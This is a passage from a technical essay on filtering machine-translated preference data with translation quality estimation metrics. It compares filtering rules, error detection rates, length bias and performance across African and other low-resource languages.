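Long responses complicate this filtering because CometKiwi's encoders accept roughly 512 tokens for source and translation together. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) translated prompts from real users into 12 languages and had a model answer them. The translated prompts averaged about 400 characters and the answers about 2,450. A developer would have to split many such answers into sentences, score each one and combine the results.

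Averaging sentence scores hides isolated errors. If nineteen sentences score 0.85 and one scores 0.45, the average is 0.83. Using the lowest sentence score exposes the error but penalises longer responses. If 1% of correctly translated sentences score below the threshold by mistake, the filter rejects 5% of correctly translated five-sentence responses and 18% of twenty-sentence ones. If the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, the filter would also score them lower than equally well-translated rejected responses. Alternatively, the filter could drop any response in which xCOMET marks a major error, though longer responses would still be more likely to be dropped because of a false alarm.

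The prompt score is probably the least reliable of the three. Mora and colleagues found that translation quality on users' prompts was slightly lower than usual and harder to estimate, because the prompts contained code and non-standard language. But the filter still has to account for the prompt, as the egg example showed.

### Rules for keeping or dropping a pair

Given the three scores, there are several simple rules:

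- The minimum rule keeps a pair if its lowest score is above a threshold.
- The mean rule keeps it if the average of the three is above a threshold.
- The chosen-only rule looks at $q_w$ and ignores the other two.
- The gap rule keeps a pair if $q_w$ and $q_l$ are close together.
- A percentile rule ranks the pairs within each language by one of these quantities and keeps a fixed share, such as the best 80%.

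The table applies the first four rules to invented scores. The first three use a threshold of 0.70, and the fourth allows a gap of at most 0.15. The scores assume a metric that gives 0.50 to any text it classifies as bad and 0.85 to the rest.

| Pair | Prompt, chosen, rejected | Corrupted? | Minimum | Mean | Chosen only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen response loses its "no" | 0.85, 0.50, 0.85 | Yes | Drop | Keep | Drop | Drop |
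| "Runny" becomes "firm" in the prompt | 0.50, 0.85, 0.85 | Yes | Drop | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Both responses come out in broken grammar | 0.85, 0.50, 0.50 | No | Drop | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| A clumsy rejected response, accurately translated | 0.85, 0.85, 0.50 | No | Drop | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| An accurate translation erases the contrast | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | Yes | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

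The minimum rule catches both corrupted pairs that contain a bad translation, but it also drops a sound pair if any one of the three translations wrongly gets a low score. If the metric wrongly gives a low score to 10% of sound translations, and these errors are independent, the rule drops 27% of pairs in which all three translations are sound ($1 - 0.9^3$).

Averaging is a poor way to find corrupted labels. A good score can offset a bad one, so the mean rule is most sensitive to damage spread across the whole pair, which often leaves the preference intact. Raising the threshold above 0.73 would remove the first two pairs in the table, but raising it above 0.74 would also remove every pair with three mediocre but harmless translations scored at 0.74.

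Checking only the chosen response takes little compute and protects the text that the model will learn to imitate. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives evidence that the quality of chosen responses matters most, so this may be the best rule for that purpose. But it can't detect an error that improves the rejected response. Suppose the rejected answer to the honey question is "Honey is not dangerous for babies". If the translation drops the "not", the rejected answer becomes true and the pair loses much of its contrast, while $q_w$ stays high.

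The gap rule comes closest to the theory because the difference between the two QE scores roughly approximates $d_w - d_l$, the extra damage to the chosen response. This suggests a one-sided version that drops a pair only when $q_w is well below $q_l$. It would keep the table's clumsy but valid pair, but it would also wrongly keep the honey pair whose rejected answer becomes true, because the mistranslation damages that answer yet makes it the better one for the reader. Neither version uses the prompt score, so a developer would have to combine the gap with a threshold on that score.

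Another weakness of the gap rule is that it compares scores for translations of two different English sources. Researchers usually test metrics on rival translations of the same source. When the sources differ, the scores can also differ because one source is harder to translate or less like the metric's training data, even if translation damaged both responses equally.

The same score can mean different things in different languages, a problem that percentile rules address by ranking pairs within each language. This removes the difference in scale and makes the retention rate (the share of translated pairs that a filter keeps) equal across languages, but corruption rates still differ. If a developer drops the worst 20% in a language where 5% of pairs are corrupted, at least three quarters of the dropped pairs are sound. Where 40% are corrupted, even a perfect ranking leaves 25% corruption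 among the pairs kept. A percentile rule also can't detect errors that don't affect the quantity it ranks by.

None of the rules detects the last pair in the table, because nothing is wrong with its translations. Changing the threshold doesn't help.

### Sound pairs with low scores

Preference data include clumsy rejected responses on purpose. A rejected response may repeat itself, break off mid-sentence or mix two languages. An accurate translation has to reproduce these faults, since they are the reason it was labeled as rejected.

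CometKiwi may well score faithful translations of bad English too low, although a metric could in principle recognise that the source has the same faults. It learned largely from news translation, where the sources are mostly well written and a repeated or broken-off sentence in the output usually meant that the translation system had failed. MetricX could have a similar problem, because some of its artificial training examples teach it to penalise translations that contain more than the source seems to require.

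If this happens often, the minimum rule and the two-sided gap rule will remove many pairs in which the rejected response was obviously bad. Those pairs have the clearest preferences in the dataset, and the remaining pairs would be the close ones, whose preferences translation flips most easily. A lower threshold for the rejected response than for the prompt and the chosen response would limit the loss. Developers can check for this by reading a few dozen of the pairs that failed only on $q_l$.

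### The gap threshold for Slovene

The best-documented gap threshold comes from Vajda and colleagues, who required the scores of two rival Slovene translations to differ by at least 0.05 before making them a preference pair. This was meant to keep noise in the 2022 CometKiwi model's scores from being mistaken for a preference. About 55% of their roughly 35,000 training pairs came from such score differences, and the rest came from more obvious faults, some of which the team had added on purpose.

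This threshold served a different purpose from a filter on translated alignment data. The Slovene labels came from the score difference, so a large gap made a label more trustworthy. In a translated alignment pair, a large gap suggests that translation damaged one answer more than the other. A developer who copied the Slovene rule and kept only pairs with a gap above 0.05 would select the pairs with the most uneven damage. Dropping those pairs would make more sense, but the Slovene work provides no evidence for using 0.05 as the cutoff.

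### A worked example

Suppose a developer translates 10,000 pairs, and 10% of them are corrupted. In this invented example, the filter flags 60% of the corrupted pairs and mistakenly flags 30% of the sound ones.

| | Dropped | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pairs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Sound pairs | 2,700 | 6,300 | 9,000 |
| Total | 3,300 | 6,700 | 10,000 |

The filter drops 3,300 pairs, of which only 600 (18%) are corrupted and the other 2,700 are sound. This lowers the corruption rate from 10% before filtering to 6% among the 6,700 pairs kept.

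Whether that is a good trade depends on how the errors affect training. If every corrupted pair is a random label flip, then by the earlier formula, $n$ pairs with a flip rate of $e$ are worth about $n(1-2e)^2$ clean ones. The unfiltered set is then worth 10,000 × 0.8², or 6,400 clean pairs, and the filtered set only about 5,200. By this measure, the developer would do better not to filter. A filter that catches the same 60% of corrupted pairs helps only if it flags fewer than about 16% of the sound ones.

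The calculation leaves out two things that favour filtering. Removing flips that cluster in one topic helps in a way that more data can't. Dropping badly translated responses may also improve the model's writing, regardless of the effect on the labels. Still, these error rates make the filter hard to justify as a way of correcting random label noise.

### Measuring how well a filter detects corruption

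To measure a filter, someone has to establish which pairs in a sample are really corrupted. Treating corrupted pairs as the positives, as in a medical test, gives three basic rates:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{corrupted pairs dropped}}{\text{all pairs dropped}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{corrupted pairs dropped}}{\text{all corrupted pairs}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{sound pairs dropped}}{\text{all sound pairs}}$$

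In the example, precision is 18%, recall 60% and the false positive rate 30%. A stricter threshold can raise recall and never lowers it, but it also drops more sound pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) lists the balance between precision and recall among the persistent challenges in detecting translation errors.

Precision also depends on how common the positives are. In *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, Garland and Berger (2026) tested QE metrics on data where people had marked the errors. In the output of one Chinese to English system, 799 of 1,177 segments contained at least one error. A filter with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 30% would have a precision of 81% on that output, compared with 18% in the worked example. High precision for finding translation errors is therefore weak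 evidence of high precision for finding corrupted pairs, which are presumably much rarer.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) evaluates a filter without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves across the scale. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly picked corrupted pair has a worse score than a randomly picked sound one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so metrics with different scales can be compared directly.

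Garland and Berger found that CometKiwi's AUROC for translation errors was between 0.66 and 0.79 on Chinese to English, and between 0.72 and 0.81 on English to German. The lowest value in each direction was for the best of the three translation systems, so errors seem to become harder to detect with the metric as translation improves. The invented filter is plausible by comparison, since a curve made of straight lines through its single known point, 30% false positives and 60% recall, has an area of 0.65. The real values could be lower for corrupted labels, which QE does not measure directly, than for translation errors.

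A metric with a higher AUROC can still do worse in part of the ranking. Garland and Berger compared CometKiwi with prismSrc, an older metric with a lower AUROC, on the output of another Chinese to English system. CometKiwi was better at picking out segments with errors at the bottom of the ranking, but prismSrc was better at picking out error-free segments at the top. A developer who wants to discard the worst 10% of pairs might therefore need a different metric from one who wants to keep only the best 10%.

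Filters are best compared at an equal retention rate. Suppose one filter keeps 67% of pairs with 6% corruption, and another keeps 40% with 5%. The second may have less corruption only because it is stricter. To find out, the developer loosens its threshold until it also keeps 67%, then counts the corrupted pairs again. When both filters drop the same number of pairs, the one that catches more corrupted pairs has higher precision, higher recall and cleaner remaining data. The comparison should also include a control that drops a random third of the pairs, which would leave corruption at about 10%.

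*Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning* used this kind of design for ordinary translation data. It compared the 10,000 sentence pairs that CometKiwi scored highest, out of about 440,000, with sets of the same size chosen by other methods or at random. Because the sets were the same size, the amount of data could not explain any difference between the trained models.

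The developer still has to choose a threshold, which is riskier with some metrics than with others. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe their entry in WMT's 2026 evaluation, a language model prompted to rate translations. For this entry, they compared two systems with similar AUROC values. One had slightly better results at its best threshold, but they fell off quickly on either side. The other did nearly as well over a wide range of thresholds. They designed their entry to have a similarly wide range, because the human ratings that year followed new guidelines and the best threshold from older data might no longer apply. A developer who sets a threshold on one dataset or language and uses it on another faces the same uncertainty.

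Estimates from a small labelled sample are also quite uncertain. At 10% corruption, 300 labelled pairs contain only about 30 corrupted ones, so a measured recall of 60% could easily be 18 percentage points too high or too low. The false positive rate is based on 270 sound pairs and is accurate to within about 5 points. A developer therefore needs far fewer labels to tell whether a filter discards too many sound pairs than to tell how many corrupted ones it catches.

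## Which damaged pairs quality estimation can detect

No published study appears to have compared QE scores with native speakers' judgements of whether translated preference labels are still correct. Two studies come close. Gureja and colleagues had native speakers relabel translated pairs, but people rather than a QE metric chose which items to remove. Laskar and colleagues used CometKiwi scores only to compare translators.

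Some researchers assume that preference labels remain correct after translation. *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (2024) argues that translation largely preserves a preference because it preserves most of the meaning and structure. The supporting evidence is thin and relies on a model's judgement. GPT-4 compared 100 pairs per language, each containing one response that the paper's model had translated from a stronger language and one it had written directly in a weaker language. GPT-4 picked the translated response, which was labelled as the better one, more than half the time, but less than 60% of the time in Spanish, French and Italian.

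The evidence for using a QE filter comes from tests on ordinary translation errors, so its usefulness for preference pairs is an inference from those tests.

### Single errors in short texts

In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) tested the 2022 CometKiwi model on small, deliberate errors. They started from 1,212 English sentences with professional Greek translations. Two translation experts wrote faulty versions of the Greek, each with one intended error, and checked that they were still fluent. This produced 1,850 examples in 15 categories. For each example, CometKiwi scored the correct and faulty translations separately, and succeeded if the correct one got the higher score.

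It succeeded in 1,748 cases (94.49%), but the categories differed a great deal:

| Error in the Greek | Correct version scored higher | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 100% | 0.110 |
| Reversed roles (who did what to whom) | 99.33% | 0.156 |
| Omission | 99.33% | 0.120 |
| Negation | 99.33% | 0.105 |
| Wrong technical term | 93.33% | 0.037 |
| Number | 89.33% | 0.015 |
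| Pronoun | 89.33% | 0.013 |
| Tense and aspect | 82.67% | 0.011 |
| Date and time | 72.00% | 0.003 |

The result for negation is encouraging, since losing a "no" is among the most likely ways for a fluent translation to flip a label. Numbers and dates are more worrying, because CometKiwi's score barely changes when a number does. In the egg example, only the number of minutes makes one response better than the other.

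Kalogeros and colleagues ran the same test on five sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into a vector. The score is the similarity between the English and Greek vectors. The best model succeeded in 89.30% of cases overall, worse than CometKiwi. However, all five scored between 93% and 100% on dates and between 97% and 99% on numbers. They did badly on pronouns (40% to 61%) and on tense and aspect (47% to 71%). A developer could reasonably use both kinds of score, or write a short script that compares the digits in the source and the translation. The script would need to handle each language's decimal and date formats.

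These figures probably overstate CometKiwi's performance on real machine translations, which differ in many small ways at once. The experts put only one error into an otherwise good translation. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes a test on naturally occurring differences. Annotators scored 200 pairs of English to Spanish translations that an automatic metric had already ranked. They gave the metric's choice the higher score in 112 cases and the lower score in 66, with 22 ties. The average scores were close (74.97 and 72.79), so many of these pairs had no obvious winner, which is also true of many translations a filter has to judge.

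### Why a threshold is harder than a ranking

In the Greek test, both versions translate the same sentence. If the sentence is about an unusual subject and CometKiwi scores all translations of it low, both scores fall equally and the comparison is unaffected. But a filter has only one translation of each text, and it compares that translation's score with the same threshold for every text.

To see how much this matters, let $a_i$ be the score that a sound translation of text $i$ would get, and $\delta_i$ the amount by which an error lowers it. The ranking test succeeds whenever

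$$a_i > a_i - \delta_i, \quad \text{that is, whenever } \delta_i > 0$$

so any drop is enough, however small. A filter with threshold $t$ flags the faulty translation only if

$$a_i - \delta_i < t$$

which also depends on $a_i$. Suppose sound translations have an average score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08, in a normal distribution, and the developer sets the threshold so that it flags 10% of them. Combining these invented figures with score differences from the Greek study gives:

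| Error | Score difference | Share the filter flags |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.105 | 51% |
| Median over all errors | 0.044 | 23% |
| Number | 0.015 | 14% |
| Date and time | 0.003 | 11% |

Used as a filter, a metric that ranks 99% of negation errors correctly would thus miss about half of them and flag wrong dates hardly more often than correct ones. These rates depend on the standard deviation. At 0.04, the filter would flag 91% of negation errors but still only 18% of wrong numbers.

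The median difference of 0.044 is also below the 0.05 minimum that Vajda and colleagues set for trusting a difference between two Slovene translations. With that threshold, they would have dismissed more than half of the Greek errors as noise.

A developer can get some of the advantage of ranking by translating each text with a second system and comparing the two scores. If the first translation scores far below the second, the first probably has something wrong with it. Unlike the gap rule, this comparison cancels out the difficulty of the source text, but it requires twice as much translation and fails when both systems make the same mistake.

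The choice of metric also matters. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) used CometKiwi, MetricX and xCOMET separately to select the 80,000 best examples from a pool of 10 million translations, and the three selections hardly overlapped. This may be partly because a pool this large contains many near-perfect translations, which the metrics rank more or less arbitrarily. The metrics may agree more on the worst translations, which are the ones a filter needs to find.

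QE also works less well on translation systems tuned to score highly on it. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* compares how well metrics ranked systems with and without the ones likely to have been tuned this way. Excluding those systems raised agreement with human raters from 0.681 to 0.747 for the reference-free MetricX-25 and from 0.526 to 0.551 for CometKiwi. If a translation system was trained on CometKiwi scores, a different metric is a better filter for its output. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, reports that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human ratings, both in Cohere's own tests and in WMT's.

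Dropping every response in which a metric marks a major error doesn't look promising either. The WMT25 organisers checked, character by character, whether xCOMET marked the same errors as human annotators. Across 16 language pairs, the larger version found about 13% of the erroneous text, and about 21% of what it marked was wrong, even though it had a human reference translation in most languages. A filter only has to detect that a response contains an error, not locate it, so it could do better. Human annotators also disagreed about where the errors were, but a second annotator matched the first far more closely than xCOMET did.

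### Unrelated text and the wrong language

Language models used for translation may keep writing after the translation is finished, answer the prompt instead of translating it, or reply in the wrong language. Older systems seldom failed in these ways. The evidence is mixed on whether QE catches these failures, even though they seem easy to detect.

CoDrift, a test set in WMT's 2025 evaluation, consists of translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent, irrelevant text. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave them high scores. In the Greek study, however, CometKiwi scored the correct translation above one with an invented statement in 98.67% of cases. Both results make sense if invented text lowers the score, but not by enough to make it low. The average drop in the Greek study was 0.064, which many thresholds would miss. Comparing the length of each translation with that of its source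 would catch the longer additions with very little computation.

Another of the 2025 test sets, MSLC25, includes empty translations and text in the wrong language or a mixture of languages. Some metrics gave unexpected scores to these cases.

The WMT25 organisers also measured how well metrics detect catastrophic translations, meaning those that a human rater scored below 10 out of 100. Many of the Arabic and Serbian ones were in the wrong dialect or script. For each metric and language, the organisers used the human ratings to pick the best possible threshold, so a developer without such ratings would do worse. They measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are:

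| Target language | CometKiwi | Metric that sees only the source | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 84% | 76% | 98% |
| Serbian | 55% | 8% | 86% |
| Icelandic | 41% | 26% | 46% |
| Estonian | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| Russian | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The middle column is a baseline because its metric doesn't use the translation, so it can't detect a bad one. In Arabic, catastrophic translations were so common that flagging nearly everything would give an F1 of about 76%, which makes CometKiwi's 84% less impressive than it looks. In Serbian, CometKiwi clearly detected some bad translations, but far fewer than a person did. In Estonian and Russian, it was no better than the baseline, although the human raters hardly agreed with each other in those languages. Automatic language identification and an alphabet check are probably better than QE for finding translations in the wrong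 language or script.

Low scores can also reflect bias in the metric. GAMBIT+, a third WMT25 test set, takes source texts that don't specify a worker's gender and pairs translations that differ only in whether the worker is a man or a woman. All the metrics in its analysis scored the two versions differently, and most favoured the masculine one overall, though often not for jobs such as nursing. A threshold could therefore remove more feminine than masculine forms from the data, even when both are correct and the preference label is intact.

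### Long responses

WMT's 2025 evaluation used deliberately difficult texts, mostly paragraph-length, which are more like the responses in preference data than single sentences are. On individual texts, CometKiwi's agreement with human raters averaged 0.484 over 14 language pairs. A control metric that used only the translation reached 0.494. CometKiwi's scores for longer texts may therefore depend mostly on how natural the translation reads. If so, it would miss many fluent errors in longer texts that it can detect in a single sentence.

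Length itself also lowers the score. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took professionally corrected translations of English documents into ten widely spoken languages and treated them as error-free. They scored the first segment of each document (one or two sentences), then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. Each step added only correct text, so a metric without length bias should have given about the same score throughout.

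All six metrics tested gave lower scores to the longer passages. On a scale of 0 to 100, when passages grew from one segment to five, CometKiwi's scores fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the language, and MetricX-24 QE's fell by 4.0 to 8.0. Scores from language models that Zhang and colleagues had prompted or trained to mark errors fell by up to 13.5 points. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so adding four segments of correct text lowered the MetricX score as much as one or two minor errors would. CometKiwi's drop is about as large as the median drop for a real error in the Greek study, assuming that its scores were converted to the 100-point scale by multiplying them by 100.

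Even careful translations contain occasional errors, so longer ones should score slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops in score are far too large for this to explain. Their argument is convincing for the larger drops, but less so for CometKiwi in the languages where its scores fell by only a point or two.

A second experiment compared longer and shorter translations of the same text. A language model rephrased reference translations, and two professional annotators per language pair had to agree that both versions were equally good. That left 1,759 pairs. An unbiased metric would favour the shorter version half the time:

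| Metric | Favoured the shorter version, from English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to mark errors | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The "from English" column is the most relevant one for developers who translate English preference data. CometKiwi was neutral there on average. Its figures ranged from 41.8% for German to 57.5% for French, but each language had fewer than 100 pairs, so chance could explain much of the variation. Responses in preference data differ in length mainly because they contain different amounts of content, so the first experiment is more relevant to a filter than this one.

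Zhang and colleagues traced the problem in MetricX-24 QE to its training data, in which long translations without errors are rare. The model had learned to expect errors in any long text. Larger versions of the model were no less biased. As a test of this explanation, they trained a version to predict the density of errors:

$$\text{error density} = \frac{\text{error score}}{\text{length}}$$

They then multiplied the prediction by the length to recover an ordinary error score. This reduced the bias in passages of more than three segments, and on standard tests the new version's agreement with human raters stayed within 1.5 points of the old one's. They did not look for the cause in CometKiwi, which was trained on a different mixture of ratings.

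The passages all had fewer than about 500 tokens because MetricX-24 QE, like CometKiwi, accepts only about 512. When a response is longer than that, the software typically cuts off the excess, so an error in the last paragraph doesn't affect the score.

Length bias can distort a dataset even if it contains no translation errors at all. Take the invented threshold from before, which flags 10% of sound one-segment responses, and suppose that five-segment responses score 0.04 lower on average. The threshold then flags 22% of them. What this does to the data depends on the filtering rule:

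- The chosen-only rule drops 22% of the pairs in which the chosen response is the long one, but 10% of those in which it is the short one. If 60% of the pairs had a longer chosen response before filtering, about 57% do afterwards.
- The one-sided gap rule, with a permitted gap of 0.15, drops about 17% of pairs with a longer chosen response and 5% of pairs with a shorter one, if the two scores vary independently.
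- The minimum rule treats these two kinds of pair alike. But it drops 39% of pairs with two long responses and 19% of pairs with two short ones, even before it considers the prompt.

The first two rules weaken any preference for longer answers in the English data. Some developers might welcome that, since models trained on preferences often become too wordy. But the effect would be unintended, and its size would vary by language.

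Prompts and responses also differ in more than length. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes using a QE metric made for African languages to filter English maths problems that GPT-4.1 had translated into Swahili. Requiring a score above 0.65 left 2,308 of 7,473 training items (31%). A check by human readers broadly supported this threshold, though the results were noisy. The questions and worked solutions had clearly different score distributions. At one point on the scale, the share of questions scoring below it differed from the share of solutions by 31 percentage points. A developer who applies one threshold to both prompts and responses may therefore filter one much more strictly than the other without intending to.

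### Scoring sentence by sentence

Splitting a response into sentences avoids the token limit and gives the metric texts like those it was trained on. The program has to match each translated sentence with its source, which can be difficult because translators merge and split sentences. SEGALE-QE, an entry in WMT's 2025 evaluation, matched sentences automatically and scored them with a version of MetricX. It gave the worst possible score to any sentence without a counterpart, then averaged the results. This penalized omissions heavily, which is useful for preference data because a translator may leave out the sentence that made a response better.

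SEGALE-QE did not clearly beat scoring the whole text at once. Its overall agreement with human raters was 0.581 on the language pairs with references, compared with 0.602 for the reference-free MetricX-25. On the two pairs without references, it did slightly better, with 0.570 against 0.554. The two entries also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of splitting.

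Splitting a response loses context. Suppose a response says "The lamp is hot. Do not touch it." In German, "lamp" is feminine, so "it" should be "sie". "Fassen Sie es nicht an" is therefore wrong here, although it is a correct translation of "Do not touch it" on its own. The same applies to a term whose translation changes halfway through a response, or a "however" that no longer contrasts with what came before. WMT made evaluating translations in context a main focus of its 2026 task.

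A simpler remedy is to keep scoring whole texts, where they fit within the model's input limit, and compare each response only with others of similar length. The developer could sort responses into length bands and drop the lowest-scoring 10% in each. This removes the length bias, but it also hides that long responses do contain more errors. Ranking by error density would hide isolated errors, as averaging sentence scores does.

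### Verdict by kind of damage

The table shows how a QE filter can be expected to handle each kind of damage. Where the basis is inference, no test exists, and the verdict is reasoned from how the metrics work.

| Damage | Can QE detect it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Broken grammar in both responses | Often, but the label is usually still right | Tests of translation errors |
| Lost negation, omission or reversed roles in a short text | Fairly often | Kalogeros and colleagues |
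| The same errors in a long response | Less often | WMT25 results and inference |
| Wrong number or date | Rarely | Kalogeros and colleagues |
| Unrelated text or wrong language | Unreliably | WMT25 test sets |
| Damaged code | Unknown | No test |
| Rejected response repaired by the translator | No | Inference |
| Wording that clashes with the prompt | Not if each text gets its own score | Inference |
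| Task that depends on English | No | Inference |
| Different preferences among the new readers | No | Inference |

An error in the prompt belongs with the same error in a response, provided the filter scores the prompt at all.

Repairs are hard to detect because they make the translation look better. A developer could instead compare how natural the source and the translation are, using a language model to estimate how predictable each text is. If a clumsy English response becomes smooth in German, the translator probably repaired it. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference pairs.

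The example in which a baseball bat becomes an animal is a borderline case. A metric that received the prompt and response as one text could in principle detect that "bat" was translated in two different ways, but it would also face the problems that come with longer texts.

Tasks that depend on English are easier to find in the English prompts than in the translations. Gureja and colleagues sorted the prompts they removed for this reason into those about English letters, words and grammar. A developer can search for requests involving rhymes, spelling or proofreading, for example, before paying to translate them.

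As translators improve, QE can detect a smaller share of the corrupted pairs, because no translation metric can detect pairs that are translated accurately but corrupted by differences in preference between cultures. Suppose a weak translator corrupts 8% of pairs through mistranslation, and cultural differences corrupt another 2%. A perfect QE metric could then detect 80% of the corrupted pairs. If a better translator reduces the 8% to 1%, only 3% of pairs are corrupted, but the same metric can detect only a third of them.

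## How quality estimation fails in different language pairs

Most of the evidence that QE metrics can detect mistranslations comes from languages with plenty of text, such as Greek, German and Chinese. In languages with less text, a metric may be unable to rank translations at all, or may rank them well but score all of them too low. A developer can correct the low scores but not the inability to rank.

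For *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) hired professionals to translate English test questions into African languages. As an extra check, they scored the translations with the QE version of AfriCOMET, which adapts COMET to African languages. For about 13 languages, most scores were between 0.7 and 1.0. For Lingala, Twi and Wolof, the average was only about 0.5, although reviewers had corrected the translations. A filter with a threshold of 0.65 would probably have discarded most of the translations into these three languages.

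Adelani and colleagues blamed AfriCOMET's encoder, which had not been trained on those three languages. They also cited an earlier test in which the metric's scores for Twi had a Spearman correlation of only 0.060 with human ratings (Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree).

### Causes of uneven performance

If a metric's encoder was never trained on Twi, its vectors for a Twi sentence carry little information about the meaning, so the regression head can't determine whether the sentence matches the English.

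In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine QE systems for this effect on FLORES-200, a set of sentences that professionals translated into 204 language varieties. They covered all 41,412 combinations of source and target. Because the translations are professional, a good QE system should score them close to 1.

Every system gave its highest average scores where its documentation listed both languages as supported. Support for the target language mattered more than support for the source. Qwen3-4B, a small general language model prompted to rate translations, averaged 0.85 with both languages supported, 0.65 with only the target supported and 0.41 with only the source supported. Developers who translate English preference data into a low-resource language usually have only the source supported, because practically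 every metric supports English. However, supported languages also tend to have more human ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

Human ratings are scarce for most languages. WMT has direct assessment scores for nearly 50 language pairs, while *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes machine translation for 1,600 languages. *IndicMT Eval* (2022) pointed out that detailed error ratings existed for English and a few other languages, so work on Indian languages relied on metrics designed around English. A metric trained without ratings in a language has to apply what it learned from other languages. It may still detect a missing sentence, but it is less likely to detect a grammatical error that has no equivalent in German or Chinese.

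In some languages, an important error may change only part of a word. In Swahili, "Do not give the child honey" is "Usimpe mtoto asali", and "Give the child honey" is "Mpe mtoto asali". The negation is part of the verb, so the encoder has to recognise a piece of a word instead of a separate word like the English "not". A translation system can also change the meaning by leaving out one accent, as in Yoruba, where "ọkọ" means "husband" and "ọkọ̀" means "vehicle".

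Score scales also differ by language. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* warns that trained metrics tend to score translations into low-resource languages lower. Training to minimise squared error makes this likely. When a model trained this way can't judge a text, its best prediction is the average rating of similar texts, so it will underrate a good translation if past translations into that language were mostly poor.

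### Ten language pairs from Africa and how well QE ranks them

In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the most detailed test of QE for African languages. They had up to six systems translate 1,500 sentences that the news site Global Voices had published in both English and French. Four of the systems were commercial (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 and Google Translate) and two were small open models. Bilingual native speakers marked additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated words, then scored each translation from 0 to 100 on how much of the meaning it kept, but not on fluency.

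The test set has 11,527 translations, between 930 and 1,210 for each of ten language pairs. Nine are the pairs on which two raters agreed reasonably well, and their test sentences came from 40 articles kept out of the training data. The tenth pair is Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique.

They compared these metrics, among others:

- AfriCOMET v1.1 uses a newer encoder, trained on 76 languages widely spoken in Africa. Its human ratings come from WMT and include no African languages.
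- SSA-COMET-MTL uses the same encoder and training method, but adds about 50,000 ratings of translations into African languages. It can run with or without a reference.
- MetricX-24 is Google's general metric.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general language model, which they gave the rating instructions and five rated examples.

The table gives the Spearman correlation of each metric's scores with the human ratings when the metric has no reference:

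| Language pair | AfriCOMET v1.1 | MetricX-24 | SSA-COMET-MTL | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Amharic | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.591 | 0.558 |
| English to Hausa | 0.388 | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.401 |
| English to Kikuyu | 0.655 | 0.464 | 0.734 | 0.703 |
| English to Kinyarwanda | 0.473 | 0.592 | 0.561 | 0.534 |
| English to Luo | 0.644 | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| English to Twi | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.659 | 0.697 |
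| English to Yoruba | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.529 | 0.531 |
| French to Ewe | 0.483 | 0.476 | 0.632 | 0.623 |
| French to Wolof | 0.407 | 0.291 | 0.689 | 0.743 |
| Portuguese to Emakhuwa | 0.134 | 0.292 | 0.237 | 0.481 |
| Average | 0.474 | 0.447 | 0.579 | 0.603 |

The best metric changes with the language. MetricX-24 ranks first of the four metrics in Amharic, Hausa and Kinyarwanda, and last in Kikuyu, Luo, Yoruba, Ewe and Wolof. With about 1,200 translations per pair, chance could explain its narrow lead in Amharic or Hausa, but not its 0.45 deficit to Gemini in Wolof. A developer who chose the metric with the highest average would pick Gemini, but might get slightly worse results in Amharic than with MetricX-24, which has the lowest average.

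Amharic has its own script and a complex word structure, yet MetricX-24 does better on it than on any of the other nine languages, which all use the Latin alphabet. An unfamiliar script therefore doesn't determine the result either.

Ratings in the target language help. AfriCOMET v1.1 and SSA-COMET-MTL use the same encoder and training method, so they differ mainly in the African ratings. The correlation rose in all ten pairs, by 0.02 in Amharic, 0.10 in Twi and 0.28 in Wolof.

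The score for Emakhuwa also rose by 0.10, but SSA-COMET-MTL still reached only 0.237. Li and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which was not trained on Emakhuwa. But the metric wasn't trained on Emakhuwa ratings either, because the team collected those only for testing. The experiment therefore can't show whether ratings would help in a language the encoder doesn't cover. The general language models did much better, with 0.481 for Gemini and 0.498 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the five examples they were given included Emakhuwa ratings.

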